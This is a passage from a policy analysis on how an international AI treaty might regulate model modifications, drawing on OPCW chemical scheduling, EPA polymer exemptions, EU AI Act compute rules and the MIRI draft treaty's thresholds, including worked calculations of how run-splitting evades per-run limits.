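The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals in October 2018. Molecules in one family have four positions that can each take a range of attachments, mostly alkyl groups of up to ten carbon atoms. Straight chains alone give several thousand chemicals, and branched chains and rings add many more. The family rule covers these molecules even if nobody has yet made them. By comparison, NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals* describes an OPCW handbook that lists 2,236 scheduled chemicals for 1997 to 2023.

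The conference of states parties adopted the proposal in November 2019, after one state objected to an earlier recommendation. On the same day it adopted a Russian proposal, annexed to OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), which included further families and single chemicals. Listing a single chemical leaves its relatives unlisted. The agent that poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2020 appears to have been such a relative, with a branch that the new families do not cover. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing "Novichok" nerve agents under control* adds that other variants may still be secret, or that someone may create more later.

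The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack, and exposed a gap in the treaty. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) states that the convention does not specify what a facility must declare when its chemicals are added to a schedule after it has started work. The OPCW's staff had to work from the existing rules. They let a facility already working with the newly listed chemicals continue if its state declared it by 2 October 2020, while a new facility had to wait 180 days after its declaration.

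An AI agreement that lists models or methods would face the same question each time the list grew, and more often than chemical controls do. Its drafters should specify whether a developer must report changes it made before the listing, and by when. They should also provide for a much faster procedure than the chemical one, since developers can derive thousands of models from a popular open model in 27 months.

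### Mixtures, and an exemption with two conditions

Many products contain a small amount of a scheduled chemical. The treaty starts with a harm-based test for these products. A mixture with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical must be declared only if the ease of recovering the chemical, and its total weight, "are deemed to pose a risk" to the treaty's object and purpose. No company could apply that test reliably, so the treaty left it to the conference to approve guidelines.

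The conference settled the guidelines for Schedule 2B and Schedule 3 in May 2000. It did not settle those for Schedule 2A until December 2009, although the OPCW's scientific advisers had set out the technical considerations in February 2001. OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A\* Chemicals* (2009) exempts any mixture containing 1 per cent or less. A mixture containing more than 1 per cent and up to 10 per cent is exempt only if the annual amount is also below the inspection threshold. This second exemption is conjunctive, meaning that it applies only if every condition is met.

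Let c be the concentration and q the amount of the scheduled chemical a plant handles in a year. For an unstarred Schedule 2A chemical, the exemption applies if

c ≤ 1%, or (1% < c ≤ 10% and q < 1,000 kg).

For a starred chemical, 10 kg replaces 1,000 kg. If neither branch applies, the ordinary declaration threshold of 100 kg (or 1 kg) decides the matter. Some invented cases for an unstarred chemical show how the conditions interact:

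| Mixture per year | Concentration | Scheduled chemical | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tonnes | 0.8% | 1,600 kg | Exempt |
| 15 tonnes | 5% | 750 kg | Exempt |
| 25 tonnes | 5% | 1,250 kg | Declare |
| 5 tonnes | 15% | 750 kg | Declare |
| 0.5 tonnes | 15% | 75 kg | No declaration, since it is under 100 kg |

The second and fourth plants both handle 750 kg, but only the fourth must declare it, because its mixture is too concentrated. The third plant's mixture has the same concentration as the second's, but the third must declare because it handles too much. In effect, the middle band raises the declaration threshold tenfold, to the level at which inspections begin. Outside the band, the lower threshold lets the OPCW learn about plants before they reach the inspection level, but within the band it loses that early view.

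The first plant in the table handles more of the chemical than any other, enough for an inspection if the chemical were pure, yet it never appears in a declaration. The treaty named both ease of recovery and total weight, but under the guideline weight doesn't count at concentrations of 1 per cent or less. The conference gave up some accuracy to get a test that requires only one laboratory measurement. That was probably sensible for chemicals, because extracting a small fraction from a very large volume takes equipment and leaves waste.

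Countries have been slow to put the 2009 limits into national law. In July 2025 the OPCW asked governments in its *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025) whether they had done so and, if not, whether they expected to in 2026. Until they all do, a mixture that needs a declaration in one country may not need one in another.

### The American exemption for polymers

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must normally notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes a new chemical. *Premanufacture Notification Exemptions*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the exemptions. One covers certain chemicals made at 10,000 kilograms or less a year. Another, section 723.250, covers many polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics.

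For one class of polymer, the rule requires a number-average molecular weight, which is the mean weight of all the molecules, of at least 1,000 and less than 10,000. It also limits the share of oligomers, which are short chains of a few units. Oligomers with a molecular weight below 500 must make up less than 10 per cent of the polymer by weight, and those below 1,000 less than 25 per cent. The law firm Keller and Heckman stresses that a polymer must meet all these criteria at once.

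An average alone would not do, because a polymer can have a respectable average and still contain many small molecules, which tend to pass into the body more easily. If a fraction wᵢ of the weight consists of molecules of weight Mᵢ, the number average is

Mₙ = 1 / Σ(wᵢ / Mᵢ).

Four invented polymers, in which all the remaining molecules weigh 5,000, show what each limit adds:

| Light molecules, by weight | Average | Below 500 | Below 1,000 | Within the limits? |
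|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% at 400 and 10% at 800 | 2,045 | 8% | 18% | Yes |
| 15% at 400 | 1,835 | 15% | 15% | No, too much below 500 |
| 8% at 400 and 20% at 800 | 1,684 | 8% | 28% | No, too much below 1,000 |
| 9% at 100 | 924 | 9% | 9% | No, the average is too low |

Each of the three failures breaks exactly one limit, so none of the limits is redundant. EPA's *Polymer Exemption for New Chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* also excludes some polymers even when they meet every limit: those that degrade or decompose, those made from ingredients missing from the agency's inventory, and some that contain particular fluorinated groups. A company that uses the exemption doesn't have to give advance notice, but it must submit a report of manufacture, so the agency still learns that the polymer exists.

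These numerical limits rest on a condition about harm. The statute lets EPA grant an exemption only if, in the agency's words, the substance "will not present an unreasonable risk of injury" to health or the environment. EPA made that judgement once for a whole class of substances, then wrote limits that a manufacturer can test. It had already reviewed more than 2,000 polymers under an earlier version of the exemption and more than 10,000 through ordinary notices (EPA 1995). For high-molecular-weight polymers that do not dissolve in water, it concluded that the probability of unreasonable risk was "exceedingly low".

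This is the most useful precedent in chemical law for drafting AI exemptions, but it would be hard to follow. A regulator could in principle study thousands of modified models, find measurable features associated with low risk, and exempt any model that has them all. But the EPA already knew which features to measure, while a regulator of fine-tuned models would have to discover both the features and their limits.

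### From samples to weights

Chemical thresholds work because an inspector can take a sample that stays the same on the way to the laboratory. A file of model weights also stays the same, and two people can confirm that they hold identical copies without showing them to each other. They do this by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short strings calculated from the files. However, changing one number in the file changes the hash completely, so comparing hashes can reveal that a model has changed but not by how much. An inspector could not use hashes to distinguish rounding the weights from removing the model's refusals.

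Models are also harder to sample than chemicals. A few millilitres from a well-mixed tank represent the whole tank but are too little to build a stockpile from. One layer of a model reveals little about how the model behaves, while the complete file gives the inspector everything the owner is trying to protect. The inspector also needs to know that the company runs that same file, and a hash can show this only if somebody calculates it on the machines in use.

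The sample is only useful if everyone accepts the test. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), the OPCW relies on a network of designated laboratories, which must keep taking part in proficiency tests to hold that status. The laboratories test for structure, which is a good enough guide to danger that a chemical can be added to Schedule 1 if it closely resembles a listed agent and has comparable properties. The test still takes expertise, so the James Martin Center wanted software to help customs officers and other non-chemists work out whether a molecule belongs to a controlled family.

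Model weights have no equivalent to this use of chemical structure, because there is no agreed pattern of numbers that marks a model as dangerous. Two files of weights can differ almost everywhere yet produce similar behavior. A developer can reorder the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, and the model will give the same answers apart from rounding. The structural traces that Shuttleworth and colleagues found distinguish adapters from full fine-tuning, so they are evidence of the training method, not its effect. An inspector can question the model and grade its answers, which is closer to testing a substance on animals than to reading its structure, but the result depends on which questions the inspector thinks to ask.

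A drafter could still borrow the idea of a family by defining it through descent. Any model derived from a listed baseline by training, merging or quantisation would also count as listed, unless the text expressly exempted it. Like the alkyl rule, this would cover variants that do not exist yet. It would also have a similar weakness in borderline cases, such as distilled models, which may inherit no weights. Because descent is a fact about a model's history, the verifier would rely mainly on records, whereas a chemist can examine the molecule.

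Chemical controls also rely on quantity. A plant cannot use the same kilogram twice, so if a factory bought ten tonnes of an ingredient and can account for only eight, the inspector can ask about the other two. Copying a model uses up nothing, so an undeclared copy leaves no such gap in the accounts. Training compute can be totalled as mass can, and a verifier can compare the operations a company declares with the capacity of its chips. But the same amount of fine-tuning compute can produce more or less dangerous changes, while every kilogram of a given scheduled chemical is equally dangerous.

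Of the three criteria, concentration is the hardest to apply to AI models. Suppose a rule exempted fine-tuning when no more than 1 per cent of the training examples dealt with dangerous biology. A developer with 1,000 such examples could add 99,000 cookery recipes and qualify for the exemption. Diluting a chemical makes it harder to recover, but a model may still learn the biology from those 1,000 examples. Also capping the absolute number of dangerous examples would prevent developers from qualifying this way, as the quantity condition does in the OPCW's middle band. The parties would still have to agree on what counts as a dangerous example, and the verifier would still need to see the data.

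## Setting a compute threshold and counting successive changes

Training compute is the obvious candidate for a numerical reporting threshold because a verifier can add it up much as it adds up kilograms of a chemical. But a limit of, say, 10²² FLOP is incomplete unless the rules also specify which version of the model counting starts from and how to treat a developer who trains the same model several times.

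### Where the count starts

Suppose a company declares a model in January, fine-tunes it in February and fine-tunes the result in March. The treaty could compare the March version with February's or with January's. The comparison with February is more useful to an inspector who wants to know what has just changed. But if every version becomes the baseline for the next, a model can change a great deal through steps that each look small. The simplest solution is to use both baselines. The declaration describes the change from the previous version, and the compute total includes all the compute used to modify the model since January.

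A hash of the weights file can identify that baseline, provided the treaty prescribes how to prepare the file. Saving identical weights in another format, or splitting them across several files, changes the hash. For an adapter, the declaration needs one hash for the original weights and another for the adapter, since the model in use consists of both. If each declaration also includes the hash of the parent model, the filings show the declared lineage of each model. The parent's hash can confirm that somebody has already declared that file, but it doesn't prove that the new model was derived from it, so a developer could still name the wrong parent.

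A merged model has several parents, and the declaration should name them all. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count a merged model's compute under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Anyone who combines existing weights must include the compute used to train them. The guidelines do not explain what to do when the parents share an ancestor. Suppose two developers each spend 10²² FLOP further training the same model, which took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and a third averages the resulting weights. Counting the ancestor twice gives 1.002 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the level at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and imposes its strictest duties. Counting it once gives 5.02 × 10²⁴, about half that level. A treaty should count the ancestor's compute once, because that training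 happened only once.

For distillation, the annex to the European Commission's guidelines explicitly excludes the compute that trained the parent model, although Technology's Legal Edge had reported the opposite. The developer counts the compute used to train the new model and, unless the training data is publicly accessible, the compute used to generate the parent's outputs, including those it discards. A distilled model can therefore have a far lower total than its parent even if it behaves much like it. A treaty could count compute the same way but should still require the developer to name the parent, or the record of its lineage will stop at the distilled model.

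### Europe's one-third rule

The AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, on the "provider", usually the company that developed the model and put it on the EU market. A company that modifies somebody else's model can become the provider of the modified version. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than one third of the compute that trained the original. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, treats significant change as the core test and the fraction as a rule of thumb. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

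The one-third rule is really a rule about data. If the original developer trained a model of N parameters on D tokens, and the modifier fine-tunes all of it on d tokens, the condition is

6Nd > ⅓ × 6ND, which simplifies to d > D/3.

Model size cancels out when the threshold is a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission wanted this result because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat large and small models differently. Training an adapter takes about 4N operations per token, where N is the model's parameter count, so the number of tokens used to train it (d) must exceed half the number used to train the original model (D) to cross the threshold.

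Suppose the original developer trained the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on 15 trillion tokens, using 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A modifier would have to fine-tune the whole model on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. The run in the example used 10 million tokens, about 1/500,000 of that amount.

Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original model took. If a modifier cannot be expected to know and cannot estimate the figure, the limit becomes one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. These fallbacks are usually stricter than one third of the compute actually used. For example, if the original used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and is not classed as a systemic risk, a modifier who knows this has a limit of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while one who doesn't has a limit of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about ninety times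 lower. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask, and original developers who keep their compute secret burden their customers. A treaty will also need fallbacks, and these are a reasonable template.

Setting the threshold at one third of the original training compute is a worse approach, because it is most lenient towards the largest models. If the original model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a developer could use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it without reaching the threshold. That is three times the level at which the AI Act presumes that a newly trained model poses systemic risk.

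Crossing the threshold also triggers fewer obligations than a treaty would need. If the original model did not pose systemic risk, the provider of the modified model must document the modification, adopt a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data. Authorities receive the technical documentation only if they request it. If the original model posed systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks and state the compute to two significant figures. Only this notification resembles a declaration. The rules also apply only if a model reaches the EU market, so they would not cover a government laboratory that fine-tuned a model and did not release it.

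### The original developer, and the April draft

None of this applies to the company that made the original model. The European Commission counts all later training by that company, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's life, however much compute it uses. The company must keep its documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, keep assessing that risk. If the model started below 10²⁵ FLOP, the company must also track the model's total training compute for the rest of its life and notify the Commission if the total will pass that level. European practice therefore already includes a cumulative count for original developers, but it produces at most one notification, because compute added after a model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't trigger another.

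The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, had proposed something different in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025).

| Case | April draft | July guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Another company modifies an ordinary general-purpose model | Limit of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | One third of the original's compute |
| Another company modifies a model with systemic risk | Limit of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | One third of the original's compute |
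| The original developer trains its model further | The same limits can turn the result into a distinct model | Always the same model |
| Another company's modification takes the total past 10²⁵ FLOP | The modifier takes on systemic-risk duties, if it should know the original's compute | No separate rule |

The July version sets a much higher limit for most models. For someone modifying an ordinary model that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the limit would have been 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP under the April draft and is now 1.7 × 10²⁴, about 500 times higher. This is partly because the Commission raised its threshold for calling something a general-purpose model from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP, but mostly because it replaced fixed numbers with a fraction of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts,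 stresses that the threshold now applies only to downstream actors.

The last row of the table matters most for successive changes. Suppose a model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and another company uses 1.5 × 10²⁴ more to modify it. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, so under the April draft that company would have acquired the duties for systemic risk. Under the July guidelines, it would not normally become a provider, because the added compute is only one sixth of the original.

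For a treaty, the April draft is the better starting point. The European Commission can leave original developers out because they already have continuing duties under the AI Act. A verifier checking whether a state is secretly improving its models would care most about the original developers, who have the most chips and expertise. The July 2025 guidelines appear to be the current version, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. But it can amend or withdraw the guidelines, so a drafter who adopts the fraction should check that it still applies.

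### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published their draft treaty in November 2025. The draft defines a training run broadly, as quoted earlier, and defines post-training as any run after pre-training (the large initial run), as well as any training of models created before the agreement. For those models, the baseline is in effect the version that existed when the agreement came into force.

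The draft lets developers train freely below 10²² FLOP. Above that, the state must report the run in advance, and on-site inspectors from the United States and China must each approve it in writing. The draft bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP and any training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred limits on what a model can do, but nobody can predict that reliably before training. They set the lowest threshold at 10²² FLOP because hobbyists would not reach it by accident and models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. The separate limit on post-training covers models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had released the weights of many of them. A treaty cannot stop people from using those models, but it might stop them from making large improvements to them.

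Scher and colleagues describe the 10²³ ban as a rule for older models, but the draft's definitions also apply it to the post-training of new ones. The line between pre-training and post-training is also unclear. If a developer finishes a broad training run, waits six months and resumes with new general data, it could call the second stage pre-training, which has a ceiling of 10²⁴, while an inspector could call it post-training, which has a ceiling of 10²³. A drafter can avoid this dispute by treating all training after the first declared version as modification, whatever the developer calls it.

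A developer could try to lower its compute total by using less precise arithmetic, in which each operation handles fewer bits. The draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so 8-bit operations count in full. The European Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

### Sixteen chips for a week

The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At the rate given earlier, 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second for each chip, 16 H100s at full speed take

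10²² ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

Chips never run at full speed for long because they have to wait for data and for each other. Scher and colleagues assume a more realistic 50% of the maximum, but they also assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit, so the two adjustments cancel.

| Total | 16-bit, full speed | 16-bit, half speed | 8-bit, half speed |
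|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 7.3 days | 15 days | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | 73 days | 146 days | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 4 years | 2 years |

The claim is therefore correct under its assumptions, which the authors call optimistic. A developer using 16-bit arithmetic would need about two weeks.

Scher and colleagues give the times for 10²² and 10²⁴ and conclude that unmonitored chips could reach the first threshold but would be somewhat impractical for reaching the second, which is prohibited. For post-training, however, the prohibited level is 10²³, shown in the middle row. An unmonitored cluster could reach it in two and a half months, or five at the slower rate, and a government or a determined company could wait that long. The permitted cluster size is therefore too large for the post-training ban, and a drafter would have to reduce the cluster size or raise the ban's threshold.

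### Other proposals

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed earlier treaty proposals and found no agreement on the compute threshold at which regulation should start. Miotti and Wasil chose 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. Some proposals have several thresholds. Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP, and would prohibit training above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

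Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight more recent texts, four of which specify thresholds. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would both require a licence above 10²⁵ FLOP and impose a ban above 10²⁷. Only the fourth, the MIRI draft, sets a compute threshold for post-training. *A Narrow Path* would instead require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, whatever their compute.

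Andrea Miotti co-wrote both the 2023 proposal that starts at 10²¹ and the 2025 one that starts at 10²⁵. This ten-thousandfold change in two years suggests that the figures depend heavily on judgement and political feasibility, because no one has measured a point at which models become dangerous. Scher and colleagues concede that their numbers are guesses.

The next table converts the thresholds into tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model, using 6 × N × D. The last column shows how many times larger than the example run of 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a single fine-tuning run would have to be to reach each threshold. Most of these thresholds apply to the training of whole models, so the comparison makes them look better suited to fine-tuning than they are.

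| Threshold (FLOP) | Rule | Tokens | Multiple of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil: regulation starts | 2.4 billion | 240 |
| 3.3 × 10²¹ | AI Office, April draft: modifying an ordinary model | 7.9 billion | 790 |
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues: report and approval | 24 billion | 2,400 |
| 3.3 × 10²² | European Commission: lower fallback | 79 billion | 7,900 |
| 10²³ | Scher and colleagues: post-training ban | 240 billion | 24,000 |
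| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues: ban on all training | 2.4 trillion | 240,000 |
| 2.1 × 10²⁴ | European Commission: one third of the assumed original | 5 trillion | 500,000 |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ | European Commission: upper fallback | 7.9 trillion | 790,000 |
| 10²⁵ | *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre: licence | 24 trillion | 2.4 million |

The example run is far below every proposed threshold. The developer would have to use 240 times as much data to reach even the strictest one. Yet a run of this size is more than enough for many kinds of fine-tuning, including some that weaken a model's safeguards.

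### Twelve runs of 9 × 10²¹

A limit that applies to each run separately invites developers to split their training. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model in twelve runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each, starting each run from the result of the last. Every run is below the MIRI draft's 10²² threshold, so the state reports nothing. The total is

12 × 9 × 10²¹ = 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP,

which is above the level at which the same draft bans post-training altogether. On 16 unmonitored H100s, at 8-bit precision and half speed, each run takes 6.6 days and the whole series 79 days. The articles on definitions and training contain no rule for adding runs together, and do not explain what separates one run from the next. A developer could save the model, stop the chips for an hour and start again.

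The developer could also split the training in parallel by giving twelve copies of the baseline to twelve small clusters, training each on different data for a week, and averaging the weights. The averaging arguably isn't training under the draft's definition. The result might well be worse than one long run would produce, but the rule would not prevent the developer from doing this.

Many developers split their training into several runs for innocent reasons. They commonly fine-tune on written examples first, then use reinforcement learning, then correct whatever went wrong. A rule that depends on the number of runs would treat two companies differently because one saved its work more often.

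The European fraction has the same flaw, because the European Commission compares "the modification" with "the original model" and gives no method for a series of modifications. If four companies in turn each add just under one third of the compute accumulated so far, none reaches the threshold, yet the final model has used (4/3)⁴, or about 3.2, times the compute of the original model. Measuring each addition against the original model instead would limit the total to about 2.3 times, but still no company would reach the threshold.

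### Adding the runs together

The remedy is to count all the training a model has received since its baseline. Let c_r be the compute used in run r. For a model m, the cumulative total is

S(m) = the sum of c_r over every run in m's ancestry since the baseline, with each run counted once.

In a simple chain, this is a running total. For a merged model, the total includes the runs behind every parent, with any shared ancestor counted once. Averaging the twelve parallel copies would therefore produce a model with a total of 1.08 × 10²³, the same as the twelve successive runs. Branches that are never merged are counted separately, so a popular open model does not approach the limit because thousands of people have each fine-tuned their own copy.

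The drafter then has to decide whether the total returns to zero after a declaration. For the twelve successive runs, with a reporting threshold of 10²² and a ban at 10²³, the choices have these results:

| Rule | Declarations | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Each run counts separately | None | Never applies |
| Running total, reset after each declaration | 6, one for every second run | Never applies, if the ban uses the same total |
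| Running total, never reset | 11, one for every run after the first | Stops the twelfth run |

Resetting the compute total after each declaration makes sense for reporting, because the verifier already knows about the earlier training and doesn't need a new declaration for every small addition. A ban needs a separate total that doesn't reset. Neither total should lapse after a year, the way annual quantities in chemical controls do, because a model keeps most of what it has learned, while a factory uses up or sells its chemicals.

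Cumulative counting is harder to administer than a limit on each run. Developers must keep records of runs they don't yet have to declare, and must pass the total on with the model. Anyone who downloads a modified model without such a record would need a fallback figure like the European ones. A total made up of many small runs is also harder to verify than one large run.

Inherited totals can also be unfair, because someone who adds a trivial amount to a model already at 9.99 × 10²¹ FLOP could cross the reporting threshold because of other people's work. A drafter could ignore all runs below some minimum, such as 10²⁰ FLOP, which covers about 240 million tokens on the 70-billion-parameter model. Developers could then avoid reporting again by splitting their training into runs below the minimum, although they would need more than a hundred runs to reach 10²² FLOP and more than a thousand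 to reach 10²³. The drafter could prevent most of this by treating all runs by one developer on the same line of models as a single run. The text would also need to cover runs that others carry out on the developer's behalf, a phrase the European Commission already uses for original developers.

Finally, the text has to define which compute counts toward the total. The European Commission uses two definitions. For models with systemic risk, developers must include the compute used to generate private training data, even data they discard. For other models, they count only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. Suppose a developer generates 100 answers of equal length at 2N operations per token, keeps the best ten and trains on them at 6N. For each token of answer length, generation takes 200N operations and training takes 60N. The wider definition gives a total of 260N,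 more than four times the narrower one. A treaty should use the wider definition, because the narrower one will greatly understate the compute used in reinforcement learning.

Honest estimates of compute will also differ. If a treaty adopted the European margin of error of 30%, a run reported as 9 × 10²¹ FLOP could have used between 6.3 × 10²¹ and 1.17 × 10²² FLOP. The parties could compare the top of that range with the threshold, or accept that an undeclared run near the threshold may be an honest mistake.

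### How good a measure is compute?

Compute has practical advantages as a measure. The European Commission chose it because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. They can do so before training starts, since large runs require them to reserve chips in advance. The calculation is even simpler for fine-tuning, because the developer knows the size of the model and the dataset and only has to decide how many times to go through the data. Scher and colleagues add that numerical limits avoid disputes over the meaning of words, and cite the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

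The alternatives to a compute threshold are also weak. Scholefield and colleagues report Heim and Koessler's objections that model architecture and training algorithms are hard to quantify and that training data quality has no standard measure. Capability tests can give different results when the tester rewords a question. Heim and Koessler describe compute as an "initial filter" for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

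Compute works as a filter for new models because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models. Critics such as Sara Hooker point out that this is an observed pattern, not a law of nature. The relationship also changes with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. On that trend, a developer limited to 10²² FLOP could, two years from now, match a model that takes 9 × 10²² FLOP to train today. Miotti and Wasil therefore proposed reviewing the threshold at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler every couple of months. The MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. That is much faster than the 27 months it took to add Novichok agents to the chemical schedules.

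The link between compute and danger is much weaker for modifications, as the earlier Icelandic example illustrates, because most of a model's abilities are already in the weights. In some experiments, narrow fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of the training data, which is a particular problem for a compute threshold.

Post-training has become a larger part of development, especially for reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should include post-training. If it covers only pre-training, developers can move more work to post-training, where the threshold does not apply.

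Few public figures exist on post-training's share of compute, and those for 2025 are too rough to test the proposed limits. Scher and colleagues give about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, and about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base. If both figures are rounded to the nearest 10²⁴, the difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to 2 × 10²⁴. At the bottom of that range, R1 would be a modification that need not be reported. At the top, it would use twenty times the compute allowed by the MIRI ban and exceed one third of the original's compute. To base a limit on evidence, drafters would first need developers to publish pre-training and post-training compute separately, which a reporting rule could require from the start.

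Lowering the threshold would not make up for the weak link between compute and danger. To catch the example run, the threshold would have to be below 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about two and a half hours on one H100. A threshold that low would cover a great deal of ordinary commercial fine-tuning, and a developer could still do harm with a smaller run. Koopmanschap and Barten found that even a facility with 100 such chips fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive external cooling equipment. With a cumulative threshold between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, a verifier would learn about large efforts to improve a model. The treaty needs a trigger that does not depend on compute for small runs that make a model dangerous.

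## Reporting changes that are substantial or outside an approved plan

A reporting rule can also depend on the kind of change a developer made, however little compute it took. Some laws require action after a "substantial" modification. Others let a developer agree on a plan of changes with the regulator in advance and return only when it wants to depart from the plan. Either approach could cover the small fine-tuning runs that compute thresholds miss. But someone has to decide whether a change is substantial or outside the plan, and the developer usually makes that judgment first.

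### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

Besides the one-third rule for general-purpose models, the AI Act has a rule about modifying "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A system is the whole product, including the model. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements on matters such as data governance, human oversight and accuracy.

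Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, part of its online edition of the Act, a change is a substantial modification if:

1. it happens after the system goes on the market or into service;
2. the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment; and
3. it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

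Because of the second condition, the same retraining can be substantial for one company and routine for another that included it in its assessment. The third condition sets no minimum size. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, adds that the definition applies whether a change raises or lowers risk, so even a change that takes a system out of the high-risk class can count as substantial.

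The European Commission's *Recital 128*, from the Act's explanatory preamble, is slightly wider. It refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A developer can judge whether a change may affect compliance before making it, but needs test results to know whether it did. A treaty should follow the recital, because a rule that depends on test results gives developers a reason not to run the tests. The biological protocol's definition by result has the same weakness.

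The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current user. For most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring and education, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Independent testing organisations take part only for some biometric systems and for products whose own safety laws require it. The provider therefore typically uses its own technical documentation to decide whether a change is substantial, and then assesses the modified system itself. National authorities can challenge its conclusions later.

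A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified version under Article 25. The original provider must then give the new provider information and technical access. But as Schnurr points out, the modifier doesn't appear to have a direct duty to tell the original provider about the change. A treaty should add this duty, because the original provider can't help a verifier trace a modification it doesn't know about.

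None of this has been tested much. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until late 2027 or 2028, and the amending regulation on EUR-Lex cites delays in preparing technical standards. The regulation also amended Article 43, but the Commission's online edition does not yet include the new wording, so a drafter should copy from the consolidated law.

### One hiring tool, five changes

Schnurr invents a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs, and then considers several ways of changing it.

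| Change | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it for internal promotions, feeds it staff records and adds video analysis | Probably, unless the first assessment anticipated this |
| The retailer uses it for every advertised job | Unclear: the purpose is similar, but it affects more people |
| The retailer retrains it on the last twelve months of applications | Unclear: the data is of the same kind, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
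| The retailer adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the settings | Unclear: no code or training data changes, but the shortlist does |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Unclear: it depends on whether the first assessment anticipated upgrades |

Four of the five have no clear answer, and these are ordinary events in a product's life. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet published its guidance on the subject. Schnurr suggests that it include lists of changes that do and do not count, as European guidance on medical software already does with worked examples and a flowchart. He also points to draft guidance on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, under which the test is whether a software update introduces risks that the original assessment did not anticipate, such as a new way to attack the product. A treaty could annex similar lists. They would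 need regular revision, but engineers can compare a change with an example much more easily than they can interpret the word "substantial".

General-purpose models pose a bigger problem because they never had a conformity assessment. Schnurr notes that the framework depends on comparison with an assessed baseline, which general-purpose systems lack. A treaty that borrowed the concept would first have to require an assessment of each declared model and put the results on file, because a verifier needs to know how the baseline behaved and a hash only identifies it.

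### Changes the provider foresaw

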